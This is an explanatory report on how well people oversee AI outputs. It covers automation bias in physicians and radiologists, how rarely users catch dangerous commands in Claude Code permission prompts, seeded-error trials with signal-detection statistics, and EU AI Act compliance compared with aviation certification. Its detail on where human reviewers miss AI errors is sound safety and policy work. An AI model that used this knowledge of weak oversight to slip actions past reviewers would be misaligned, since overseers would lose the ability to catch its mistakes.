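Between June and August 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. The researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations on three of the six cases for a randomly chosen half of the physicians.

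According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the physicians with flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. If all of it came from the three flawed cases, the loss on those cases was about:

*14 × 6/3 = 28 points*

About 70% of participants in each group consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician. The AI can't have misled those who didn't consult it, so the loss among those who did was probably larger than the overall figure.

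The trial was small and had no group without AI. Every physician had taken the course, so the trial doesn't show whether the course helped. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes an experiment with 223 health professionals that did include a comparison without AI. Correct advice helped them a great deal, but wrong advice pushed their accuracy well below what they achieved alone. The review also notes that people defer more when an output is harder to check.

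Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
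|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups of radiologists performed almost identically, so testing them only with correct suggestions would have hidden most of the effect of experience. The percentages shouldn't be read as error rates for real screening, because the AI was simulated and a product that was wrong in 30% of cases would probably not stay in clinical use for long.

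### Programmers and the approve button

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it takes an action. In August 2026 Anthropic made an automatic check the default instead for most of its subscription plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gives as one reason that users approve 97% of the permission requests, which suggests that they approve out of habit.

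The 97% approval rate does not by itself show that users are inattentive, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe. Anthropic also tested how people respond to requests they should refuse, which is a better measure. According to the software site Hyrax, testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The share they stopped fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automatic check stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

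Fatigue evidently made the testers worse, but they were already missing five of every six dangerous commands at the start, so shorter sessions would not have fixed the problem. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, since an agent that doesn't stop to ask is more useful to customers. A full comparison would need to include how often people and the automatic check each block safe commands.

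The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before it starts work. They may reject a plan out of preference rather than because it contains a mistake, so the figure doesn't measure how often they catch errors. But it suggests that people pay more attention to one decision about a whole task than to the fiftieth decision about a small part of it.

Users also supervise differently as they gain experience. In an earlier Anthropic study, new users let the agent run without approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder. Among users with at least 750 sessions, the share was over 40%, and the rate of interrupting the agent had risen from 5% to about 9%, according to a summary by jc-aiwiki. Experienced users seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That may be a sensible use of their attention, but the figures don't show whether they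 interrupt at the right moments. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone.

### Losing the skill to check

Overseers need to be able to judge a case without the machine, and Bainbridge predicted that this ability would fade. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues looked for such an effect in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). They followed 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Each doctor had performed over 2,000 colonoscopies.

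The researchers compared 1,443 examinations in which the doctors did not use AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 examinations before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of the 648 afterwards, according to The ASCO Post. HMP Global Learning Network reports that the 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be small or large.

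After the AI was introduced, patients were randomly assigned to be examined with or without it, but the comparison of results before and after its introduction was not randomised. The patients or the doctors' workload may have changed in that time. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but that accounts for only some of the possible changes. The doctors may have lost skill, or they may have become used to the AI directing their attention and looked less actively without it. Either problem would make an overseer worse at finding what the AI misses, though the study did not test this directly.

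### What a better screen has changed

Interface design has changed how quickly people find errors and how readily they accept advice. There is much less evidence that it helps people leave correct outputs alone.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. With the usual display, a long list of the agent's steps and summaries, participants missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then built an interface that stated what the task required and what the agent had assumed. Participants found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. The added confidence is a drawback when accuracy does not improve, because a confident overseer has less reason to look again.

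According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, explanations of AI recommendations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong ones.

Changing the order of work has had more effect on deference. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) discusses research in which people had to think about a case for a while before making a final decision. This partly counteracted the influence of the AI's answer, but people liked the system less. An employer could also show the score only after the recruiter has reached a view. Both methods take time, and the employer may have bought the software to save time.

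Professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study could see how each of an applicant's characteristics contributed to the AI's grade, but still overrode advice that would have earned them more money. This evidence comes from only one interface, but it does not suggest that showing the AI's reasons will prevent bad overrides.

Overseers may also notice an error without acting on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts how far they agreed with each rating. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. Yet they rarely revised their own ratings, even when they had noticed a problem with the AI's. An expert whose own rating was already right had no reason to change it, so this is weaker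 evidence of deference than it may appear. But it shows why a test should record what overseers noticed separately from what they did.

### When a person helps

The *EduPanel* figures can also show how much depends on the frequency of errors. Suppose that the experts had overruled every rating they disagreed with, and that their corrections were always right. With *e*, *m* and *w* again standing for the shares of wrong outputs, missed errors and spoiled correct outputs, oversight reduces the number of errors only if:

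*e > w / (1 − m + w) = 0.10 / (0.44 + 0.10) ≈ 0.19*

These experts would improve an AI that was wrong more than about 19% of the time and make a more accurate one worse. If the AI was wrong 5% of the time, they would raise the share of wrong ratings to about 12%. The calculation treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which they often aren't. It also assumes that the experts override the AI whenever they disagree with it. If they sought a second opinion instead, many of the false alarms would take up time without reducing accuracy.

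Rare errors also make oversight harder because people learn to stop checking. Sterz and colleagues point out that it is rational to shift attention away from a reliable system, and that a long spell without bad consequences can lead to "learned carelessness". Most experiments include far more errors than a good product would make, so they may overstate how alert people would be at work.

People help most when they know something the AI doesn't, or make different mistakes. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases, in which groups that combined people and AI models were more accurate than either alone because their errors differed and tended to cancel out. The result suggests that an overseer adds more by judging independently than by reacting to the AI's answer, although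 combining separate answers is not the same as overseeing a machine. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tried a tool with 70 clinicians in which the clinician and the AI each assessed the case independently, and the AI then synthesized the two assessments.

Independent information also helped in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), in which a person worked with a team of AI agents on three live experiments. Errors that the person caught in others' work made up 18%, 8% and 18% of all corrections. The agents usually found problems in code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical and scientific sense. These percentages leave out errors that nobody caught, so they do not measure how safe the results were. The person almost never fixed the errors, which suggests that an overseer can be useful without being able to do the machine's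 job.

Time and feedback matter too, though the evidence is less direct. Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, says overseers often have many cases to review and little time (reported in Hindi, 2025). On feedback, Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who had encountered a system's errors in training became better at spotting them later. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment complained that they never learned whether their decisions, or the AI's, had been right, and they wanted guidance on when to override. Without feedback or guidance, a recruiter who wrongly distrusts the software cannot discover the mistake.

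### Green's case against relying on overseers

Green had made a broader argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, last revised 2022), which surveyed 41 such policies from around the world and found two flaws. First, the policies depend on people being able to oversee the algorithms, and the evidence suggests that they can't. Second, the policies therefore legitimize faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing them. They create a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors shift the blame to the person who was supposed to be watching.

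The second point is more serious because it means that ineffective oversight can do harm, not just waste a reviewer's salary. Suppose a benefits agency could not have defended using an unreliable fraud detector without human review, and got it approved by promising that an official would review every case. If the official approves nearly everything, claimants are worse off than they would have been with no oversight rule. If the agency would have used the software anyway, even a weak reviewer is an improvement. So the argument depends partly on whether promises of oversight lead to the adoption of systems that would otherwise have been rejected, which the experiments on overseers don't measure.

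Green would move the main safeguard from the individual to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the justification before the agency went ahead. This is similar to the flight deck rule, which also requires evidence in advance.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

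Sterz and colleagues accept much of the criticism but think it is too early to dismiss human oversight. The evidence is mixed, and in some studies people did catch a machine's errors. They think neither side can argue productively without first defining "effective". Starting from the aim of reducing risk, they conclude that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold. The examples in the table apply these conditions to the recruiter.

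| Condition | What the recruiter needs | What could take it away |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power: being able to make a relevant difference | An override that changes the shortlist | Rejections that go out before anyone reviews them |
| Epistemic access: knowing enough about the situation | The diploma, and knowledge of where the software fails | A few seconds for each file |
| Self-control: being able to decide and follow through | The ability to stay attentive | Exhaustion or monotonous work |
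| Fitting intentions: wanting to do the job properly | A wish to treat applicants fairly | A target for filling posts quickly |

The conditions help explain the three failures. An overseer who misses an error typically lacks epistemic access, or self-control if their mind wandered. One who notices the error and still defers to the system may have all the necessary knowledge but conflicting intentions. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseers who must file a report whenever they override the system, and who let an output stand because they could not easily justify changing it. A rule meant to make overseers more careful could make them more deferential. Overseers may override a correct output because they know too little or want to feel needed.

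Sterz and colleagues find that Article 14 covers causal power and epistemic access fairly well but barely addresses intentions. The Joint Research Centre's interviews suggest that this gap matters. Participants put their company's interests first when these conflicted with their own view of fairness, and a clearer screen would not have changed that. Gaudeul and colleagues' full report on the experiment, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), calls for monitoring the decisions that people and AI produce together, because testing the AI alone would miss the bias that people add. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) builds on the four conditions and suggests that more satisfying work could encourage better intentions, but concedes that designers can't prevent bad ones.

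The four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set out are a good reply to the claim that people cannot oversee AI, because they replace a general verdict with questions about a particular job. They are a weaker reply to Green's concern about legitimacy, because each condition is a matter of degree and Sterz and colleagues do not say how much of each is enough. Unless somebody measures how overseers perform, a vendor could claim that its overseers meet all four, much as it might now claim that they are "effective".

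## Could effective oversight be specified and tested?

No provider in Europe yet has to measure how well people oversee its AI system, and the documents that might explain how to do so are unfinished, optional or both. Providers could measure it by planting mistakes (seeded errors), as researchers have done, and counting how many the overseers catch. Fairly simple statistics can then show how strong a conclusion that count supports.

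First, someone has to decide what "effective" means. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) takes it to mean human involvement that has "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes". Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Under either definition, a provider would have to compare results with and without an overseer.

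Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of ambition for human oversight. In a handover, a person takes over when the AI fails. In error detection, the person spots bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person also leaves good outputs alone often enough that person and AI together do better than either would alone. Article 14 says oversight should prevent or minimise risks, which seems to require more than error detection, because an overseer who spoils as many outputs as they rescue has not reduced risk. But the article does not require synergy, which the experiments suggest few teams achieve.

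### What exists so far

The European standard on human oversight will probably be the most important document for providers, because following it could earn them a presumption of compliance. The standards bodies had planned to cover oversight, logging and transparency in one draft, prEN 18229-1. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) lists that draft as now covering only logging. Oversight has its own draft, prEN 18229-3. DIN, the German standards body, published the English text as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October.

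The draft's headings look promising. They include reaction times, overload, and what to do when a person cannot technically intervene in real time. Another clause covers ways to keep the reviewers of a biometric match independent of each other. Clause 5.5.2 is titled "Testing for automation bias", which goes beyond the Act's wording about awareness. The title doesn't specify whether the test needs representative users or a provider's own engineers could try out the screen. All the material on automation bias fits on one page, so it is unlikely to describe a trial in much detail.

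The draft also applies to every sector, according to its British listing, BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*. A standard that broad can require providers to set a target for catching errors, but it can hardly set the same target for recruiters, radiologists and border guards.

The European Parliament's research service reports that the Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023, and that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. To speed up the work, CEN and CENELEC (2025), the two bodies responsible, decided that AI standards could skip the final vote after a successful public enquiry, which would leave comments from the enquiry for the next version. If the oversight standard takes this route, any September comments that clause 5.5.2 was too vague may not be addressed until then. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman called for more openness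 about how these standards are developed, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Access to the oversight draft costs at least €105.

ISO/IEC's international draft, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), is for organisations of every type. The German comment period on it ended on 16 February 2026. The guidance would not give providers a presumption of compliance with the AI Act unless Europe adopted and cited it.

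The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only whether a system is high-risk. Guidelines on meeting the requirements are still to come. Duball reported in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that even this draft was about three months late when it appeared on 19 May 2026.

The most concrete advice on testing comes from AESIA (2025), the Spanish AI supervisory agency, which recommends that systems include "a forced error mode" to test future users' judgement and their confidence in the system. For an insulin pump, one of the agency's running examples, the mode would have to show a doctor a wrong dose without letting it reach a patient. AESIA also recommends an assessment after training to check that people have absorbed it.

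| Document | Status in late 2026 | Force | Trials with representative users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European draft prEN 18229-3 | German comment period ended on 7 October | Optional, with a presumption of compliance once cited | Has a clause on testing for automation bias, but its title does not specify who takes part |
| International draft ISO/IEC 42105 | German comment period ended in February | Guidance | Not as a requirement |
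| Commission guidelines on high-risk requirements | Announced in the May draft on classification | Not binding | Unsettled |
| Spanish guideline | Revised in December 2025, with another update planned | Not binding | Recommends testing future users with forced errors |

### Checklist or trial?

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a range of methods, from checklists to experiments. A checklist might cover whether the system has a stop button and whether somebody has told the overseers about automation bias. In an experiment, overseers would work with the system for a set time while researchers recorded which bad outputs they noticed and corrected.

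Punzi and colleagues offer a detailed checklist for recruitment software. They ask, for instance, whether more than one person oversees each case, whether recruiters can correct parsing errors by hand, and whether the system presents several alternatives instead of one prediction. They even ask how the frequency of monitoring ensures that people detect anomalies accurately and in time. These questions are useful, but a provider could answer all of them truthfully and in some detail without knowing whether recruiters catch 10% or 90% of misread diplomas.

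Paperwork can still reveal problems that a trial would miss. When Gaube and colleagues filled in their own template for a hiring system, they noticed that two designated overseers might each leave the checking to the other. An experiment with recruiters working alone would not have shown this. A small company can also afford a checklist. An experiment needs people who know how to design one, and its results may not apply to another workplace.

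Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives unclear results. But checklists rarely give unclear results, because an item such as a stop button is either present or absent. Aviation has a better trigger. The evidence a manufacturer must provide depends on a feature's novelty, complexity and integration. Under a similar rule for AI, a familiar tool that sorts CVs by postcode might need only a description, while a new one that scores people's potential would need a trial.

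### Hits, misses and needless overrides

Signal detection theory deals with decisions made on imperfect evidence. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who oversee AI. Rejecting a wrong output is a hit, and accepting it is a miss. Rejecting a correct output is a false alarm, and accepting it is a correct acceptance.

Suppose recruitment software produces 1,000 scores, of which 20 are wrong. The recruiters catch 70% of the wrong scores and reject 5% of the correct ones.

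| | Recruiter rejects the score | Recruiter accepts the score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 wrong scores | 14 hits | 6 misses |
| 980 correct scores | 49 false alarms | 931 correct acceptances |

The recruiters make 63 overrides, and the share with a good reason is:

*14 / (14 + 49) ≈ 22%*

That percentage is low mostly because the software is rarely wrong. If 200 of the 1,000 scores were wrong, the same recruiters would make 140 justified overrides and 40 needless ones, so 78% of their overrides would be justified. An employer therefore can't judge recruiters by this percentage without knowing how often the software is wrong.

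With 14 hits and 49 false alarms, oversight reduces total harm only if letting a wrong score through is more than 3.5 times (49/14) as harmful as a needless override. That is easily true if an override merely sends the file to a colleague for a second look, but probably not if it takes an interview away from someone who deserved it.

Accuracy is a poor measure here. These recruiters made the right decision in 94.5% of 1,000 cases, but a recruiter who accepted every score without reading anything would be right in 98%. According to OECS, an open encyclopedia of cognitive science, accuracy mixes how well people can tell the two kinds of case apart with how much evidence they want before they act.

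The theory separates them. Its measure of the first, *d′*, is the distance between the hit rate and the false alarm rate after converting both into standard deviations on a bell curve, an operation written as *z*. For these recruiters:

*d′ = z(0.70) − z(0.05) ≈ 0.524 + 1.645 ≈ 2.17*

If the provider then adds a banner telling recruiters to be suspicious of the scores, they will be no better at telling good scores from bad ones, but they will override on weaker evidence. With *d′* still at 2.17, they might catch 86.1% of the wrong scores and reject 13.9% of the correct ones, which means about 17 hits instead of 14, and 136 false alarms instead of 49. The banner would look like a success in a test that counted only the errors caught.

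A screen that showed the diploma beside the score might raise *d′* itself. At a *d′* of 3 and the original 5% false-alarm rate, the recruiters would catch about 18 of the 20 errors with no additional needless overrides. These calculations use the simplest version of the theory, in which the evidence for right and wrong scores follows two bell curves of the same width, and real recruiters won't fit it exactly. But any trial has to include correct outputs and report the rates of both caught errors and needless overrides. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a new screen helps recruiters recognize errors or just makes them override more often.

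### How many seeded errors are enough?

If recruiters catch all of 29 independent seeded errors, the result supports a detection rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence. The arithmetic is the same as for the A320's trial flights. If the true rate were exactly 90%, the chance of catching all 29 would be:

*0.9^29 ≈ 0.047*

A perfect score on 59 errors supports a rate of at least 95%, because if the true rate were 95% or lower, a perfect score would occur less than 5% of the time (0.95^59 is about 0.048). Supporting a rate of at least 99% takes a perfect score on 299 errors.

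These are the smallest possible tests, and good designs would often fail them. Recruiters who catch 95% of errors would get through 29 without a miss only about 23% of the time. A larger test can allow some misses and still support the 90% rate, such as one among 46 errors or four among 100. Recruiters with a true rate of 97% would pass the 100-error test about 82% of the time.

All of this assumes that the errors are independent, meaning that catching one makes it no more likely that the next one gets caught. Suppose that 80% of recruiters catch every error and the other 20% never look. The average detection rate is 80%, well below the target. If a provider gives all 29 errors to one recruiter, it has an 80% chance of picking a careful one and getting a perfect score. If it gives one error to each of 29 recruiters, the chance of a perfect score is:

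*0.8^29 ≈ 0.0015*

The first test mostly measures one person. Testing several people with several errors each falls somewhere in between, and statisticians have a rough correction for it. With 10 recruiters, 10 errors each and a correlation of 0.2 between one recruiter's results, the 100 errors are worth about as much as:

*100 / (1 + 9 × 0.2) ≈ 36*

independent ones. That would be enough for the 29-error test, but not for the 59-error one.

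Testing with only one kind of error has the same problem. If all 29 errors involve foreign diplomas in the same awkward layout, a recruiter who spots the first will look for the rest. Even if different recruiters see them, the result is little evidence of whether recruiters would notice that the software has dropped five years of experience from a CV.

Some errors also exist only across many cases. To seed a bias against women, the provider would have to alter the scores in a whole set of applications, so 29 seeded errors would take 29 sets. A recruiter reading one file at a time might be unable to notice the bias. Gaube and colleagues would assign this to a separate layer of oversight, in which somebody monitors the combined results over days or weeks, and a trial should then test that person instead. Testing won't work for some disputes about fairness, because people have to agree on the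 right answer before anyone can seed an error. Langer and colleagues point out that fairness has several definitions and that no system can satisfy them all at once.

### Does aviation's objection apply?

The FAA declined to set criteria for how often crews may err in a trial. This seems to count against any pass mark for overseers, but part of the FAA's reasoning does not apply to tests with seeded errors. In a flight deck trial, nobody knows in advance which errors the crew will make or how many opportunities there were for each, so an error rate has no sensible denominator. With seeded errors, the system makes the mistakes and the tester decides how many there are, so if recruiters catch 26 out of 29, the denominator is known.

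The rest of the objection does apply, because a provider can raise detection rates by testing with easy mistakes, such as the large errors that the *EduPanel* experts caught most often. A detection rate is meaningful only for a particular set of errors, so the provider shouldn't be able to choose that set freely.

People may also behave differently in a trial. A recruiter who knows there are errors to find will probably look harder than in ordinary work. Withholding this from participants only partly solves the problem, because they will find out once mistakes turn up every few minutes.

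Realistic trials take a long time, though. If 2% of scores are wrong in normal use, a trial with 29 errors at that rate needs 1,450 files, or about 48 hours of reading at two minutes a file. Raising the error rate to 20% cuts the reading to under five hours, but it also changes the recruiters' task, because with one file in five wrong they have more reason to doubt each score.

An employer could instead mix seeded files into real work. Ten recruiters who each get one a day would together see 60 in six working days, with almost no change to their routine. The seeded files should describe invented applicants, so that no real person suffers if a recruiter misses the mistake. The employer should tell recruiters about the practice, both out of fairness and because they would otherwise discover it and feel tricked.

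Bainbridge warned, though, that people trust a system less if it seems to fail more often, so seeding errors may lead recruiters to override correct outputs. Seeding may also keep recruiters alert only while it continues, in which case the result would hold only for employers that keep doing it. Permanent seeding might be acceptable in airport security and similar jobs, but a small firm that hires twice a year has too few files to hide the errors in.

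A bad result in a seeded-error trial is therefore fairly trustworthy, and a good one less so. If recruiters who expect mistakes still miss half of them, they are unlikely to do better when they are tired and expect none. A good result shows only what people can do with that screen in the trial's conditions.

### A test plan for the recruitment software

Under aviation's method, the provider would first set out what the software is for and what the recruiter has to do. Suppose the software scores 150 applicants for each job and the recruiter checks each score before a rejection goes out. The recruiter's tasks are to read the score, find files the software has misread, correct them, and make sure the correction takes effect in time. The provider would then concentrate the trial on new or complicated features, such as the score and the flag for doubtful files, and would not need to test simple,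 familiar ones, such as an alphabetical list of job titles.

Next it would write down the claim the trial has to support. The claim might be that trained recruiters, reading no more than 30 files an hour, catch at least 90% of misreadings that would change the shortlist and wrongly change no more than 5% of correct scores. Such a claim could serve as one of Article 9's thresholds, though the 90% is only an example. If the software gets 2% of scores wrong and recruiters catch 90% of the errors, they miss two errors in every 1,000 scores. They would miss the same number if the software got 1% wrong and they caught only 80%, so a single detection rate for all products would make little sense.

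The scenarios can borrow from the accidents.

| Scenario for the recruiter | What it borrows from aviation |
|---|---|
| A foreign diploma in a layout that really does confuse the software | Boeing moved the stabiliser directly and left out the false sensor reading and its alerts |
| A filter already set to "required" when the job advert says "preferred" | At Strasbourg, the crew had to notice a mode that was probably already wrong |
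| A misread file that arrives with several unrelated warnings | On the 737 MAX, the alerts drew attention away from the stabiliser |
| A correction made just before the rejections go out | A crew needs to know whether its action has worked |

The first row matters most for how the provider creates the test errors. It is better to feed the software files that it actually gets wrong. Taking a correctly scored file and changing the number on the screen from 82 to 22 is easier, but the panel beside the score may still list the diploma correctly, which gives the recruiter a clue that a real misreading would not.

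The provider could test 100 working recruiters from a range of employers, including the least experienced people its instructions allow to do the job. Its own staff should not take part, for the same reason that test pilots were a poor guide to airline crews. Participants would get only the training that customers get. If that training uses AESIA's forced error mode, the trial needs different errors so that participants can't spot them from memory.

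Each recruiter would read 50 files, one of which contains a seeded error, so the error rate stays at 2% and no recruiter sees more than one error. With ten kinds of error and ten different files of each kind, the trial would cover 100 errors and 4,900 correct scores. At the claimed pace of two minutes a file, the reading would take about 167 hours in total, plus training. That is a significant expense for a small company, but not an excessive one for a product that will be used to assess thousands of people.

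Testers should send files at the fastest pace the provider's instructions allow, with the usual interruptions, and should test some participants near the end of a working day. A test at 30 files an hour would not show whether oversight works at an employer that demands 60. For each seeded error, the testers should record whether the recruiter opened the relevant document, whether they noticed the mistake, what they did about it, and how long each step took.

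The provider should agree on the pass mark beforehand with whoever will judge the result. Under the 90% claim, the recruiters could miss no more than four of the 100 errors. The provider should also look at each kind of error separately, although catching all ten of one kind supports a detection rate of only about 74% for that kind. If recruiters miss three of the ten dropped work histories, the provider has a reason to redesign the screen, even if they catch every other error and pass overall. For needless overrides, the provider should compare the 100 recruiters' individual rates, because the 49 correct files that each one reads are not independent either.

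Judging by the experiments so far, many existing products would fail. A provider whose product failed could improve the screen, add a second automatic check, or stop relying on recruiters to catch errors they miss.

Passing once would not settle the matter for good, because AI products change often. Langer and colleagues leave open how frequently to repeat such tests, and mention software updates and changes of staff as possible occasions. An update that makes the software more accurate might seem a safe exception, but it isn't. Suppose that the old version gets 20 scores in 1,000 wrong and recruiters catch 70% of them, so six get through. The new version gets only ten wrong, but those are the subtle ones, and recruiters catch 30%:

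*10 × (1 − 0.3) = 7*

More wrong scores now reach applicants, even though the software has improved and the screen design has not changed. The provider would need to rerun at least the scenarios that the update affects, using errors that the new version makes. Between updates, testing could continue with a few files containing planted errors, mixed into everyday work. These might also reveal a gradual loss of skill unrelated to updates.

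## Who checks compliance, and what happens after a failure?

A company that tests its recruitment software with seeded errors does not have to show the results to anyone outside the company before selling the product, whereas the maker of a cockpit panel has to wait until an aviation authority accepts its evidence. Independent investigators examine a serious air accident, but the AI Act leaves the first investigation of an AI incident to the provider.

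### A cockpit panel

A manufacturer that has designed a new autopilot panel for an airliner agrees with the authority on which trials will count as evidence, runs them and writes up the results. Someone must then make a "finding", a formal judgement that the evidence shows compliance with a particular rule. In the United States, that person can be an FAA official or an employee of the manufacturer authorised by the FAA.

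Some large manufacturers have whole units of such employees. Adams and Reese's *Organization Designation Authorization*, a law firm's overview, explains that the unit reports to the FAA and in effect acts as its agent. The unit can review a design, find that it complies and draft the data sheet for the type certificate. The FAA then assesses the unit's work and issues the certificate only if it agrees. Under the FAA's regulations, the unit's staff must have the expertise to make these findings. The FAA can inspect the unit's records at any time. It can also reserve findings for itself, in which case the unit can't issue an approval until the FAA has made them.

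The FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005) explains that this arrangement is meant to let the agency concentrate on the most safety-critical matters. The obvious weakness is that the company pays the employees who judge its work. The Joint Authorities Technical Review reported signs of undue pressure on such employees during the approval of the 737 MAX. In 2020, according to notes to the U.S. Code, Congress deleted from the law an instruction to "ensure full utilization" of delegated powers.

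The FAA was more cautious about the flight deck rule. Until authorised employees had shown the necessary knowledge and skills, they might only be allowed to recommend findings, which FAA staff would review. The agency still wanted to delegate eventually, because this would reduce the burden on both sides. Its caution seems right. Engineers have accepted methods for calculating whether a bracket will hold, but the result of testing whether a busy crew will notice a wrong mode depends on the scenario, and an employee with a deadline has a reason to choose an easy one.

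Once an aircraft is in service, its manufacturer must report certain failures to the FAA, generally within 24 hours of identifying them. These are technical failures such as fires and faulty flight controls, so the reports would not normally include cases where a pilot misreads the panel and recovers. Pilots can report such mistakes to a confidential scheme that NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes names before publishing the reports, and the FAA generally does not penalise a pilot for an unintentional violation that the pilot reports within ten days. In the EU, pilots must report many such events, and the law limits punishment for honest mistakes.

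If the aircraft crashes in the United States, the NTSB investigates. It is independent of the FAA, so it can criticise the agency that approved the panel. The manufacturer supplies experts, but the NTSB writes and publishes the conclusions. Under international rules, these investigations aim to prevent accidents, not assign blame, and US law keeps the NTSB's reports out of lawsuits for damages. The NTSB can only recommend changes, but the FAA can make them compulsory through an airworthiness directive, which operators must follow to keep flying the aircraft. After a single crash, a directive can require a new panel on every aircraft of that type.

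### Recruitment software

The recruitment software does not need a certificate. The table, based on Osborne Clarke's text of the AI Act with the 2026 amendments, shows who assesses a high-risk AI system before it goes on sale. A notified body is an independent assessor that a national authority has designated.

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Recruitment, lending, education and most other listed uses | The provider |
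| Biometric systems that fully follow harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometric systems where standards are missing or the provider has not fully followed them | A notified body, or a public authority if police, immigration or asylum services will use the system |
| AI in products such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the law on that product specifies |

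Adding high-risk AI to a medical device or a lift does not by itself require the manufacturer to use an outside assessor. Machinery used to be in the same group as these products, but *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the 2026 amendments moved it to the group that includes aviation, where each sector's own law applies.

A notified body can demand more evidence or run its own tests. It could, for example, ask the provider of a face recognition system to test whether the two human checkers catch false matches. Until a standard on oversight is finished, providers of biometric systems will need a notified body. Providers of recruitment software will assess their own compliance whether or not there is a standard.

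That provider must check that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, that its technical documentation shows the product complies, and that its design process and monitoring plan match the documentation. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for compliance, and registers the product in an EU database.

The technical documentation is the closest equivalent to an aircraft manufacturer's compliance file. It must contain an assessment of the oversight measures the system needs, a description of the tests and compliance metrics, and signed and dated test reports. Small companies may use a simplified form. The provider must keep the file for ten years but has to hand it over only when an authority asks.

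Software already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, much as older aircraft remain under older rules. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

### Could an inspector show that oversight was ineffective?

National market surveillance authorities check products after they go on sale. If one company makes both the recruitment software and the general-purpose AI model it runs on, the European Commission's AI Office does this instead. Anyone can complain to a national authority. The authority must evaluate a system if it has sufficient reason to think the system presents a risk, and it can order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall the product, with a deadline of no more than 15 working days.

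Suppose several applicants with foreign diplomas complain, and an inspector starts with the documentation. If the provider never tested whether recruiters can catch misread diplomas, the inspector can question the provider's compliance with Article 9, which requires testing. If the provider did test this, the inspector has to check whether oversight works at this employer.

The logs may not show much. For recruitment software, they only have to cover events relevant to identifying risks, monitoring the product after sale and monitoring its operation. A provider could plausibly leave out whether a recruiter opened the diploma and how long they spent on the file. Logs only have to be kept for six months, so the evidence may be gone before an applicant complains.

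Even complete logs would not be enough. If recruiters changed 1% of scores, they may have caught every error or hardly any. The inspector would need qualified people to reread a sample of files. Suppose they reread 1,000 files, find that the software scored 20 of them wrongly, and see from the logs that recruiters had corrected five of the 20. The detection rate is:

*5 / 20 = 25%*

With only 20 errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 49%. That range is wide, but it would support the conclusion that recruiters were missing more than half of the software's errors. At two minutes a file, the rereading would take about 33 hours, which an authority could manage in a serious case.

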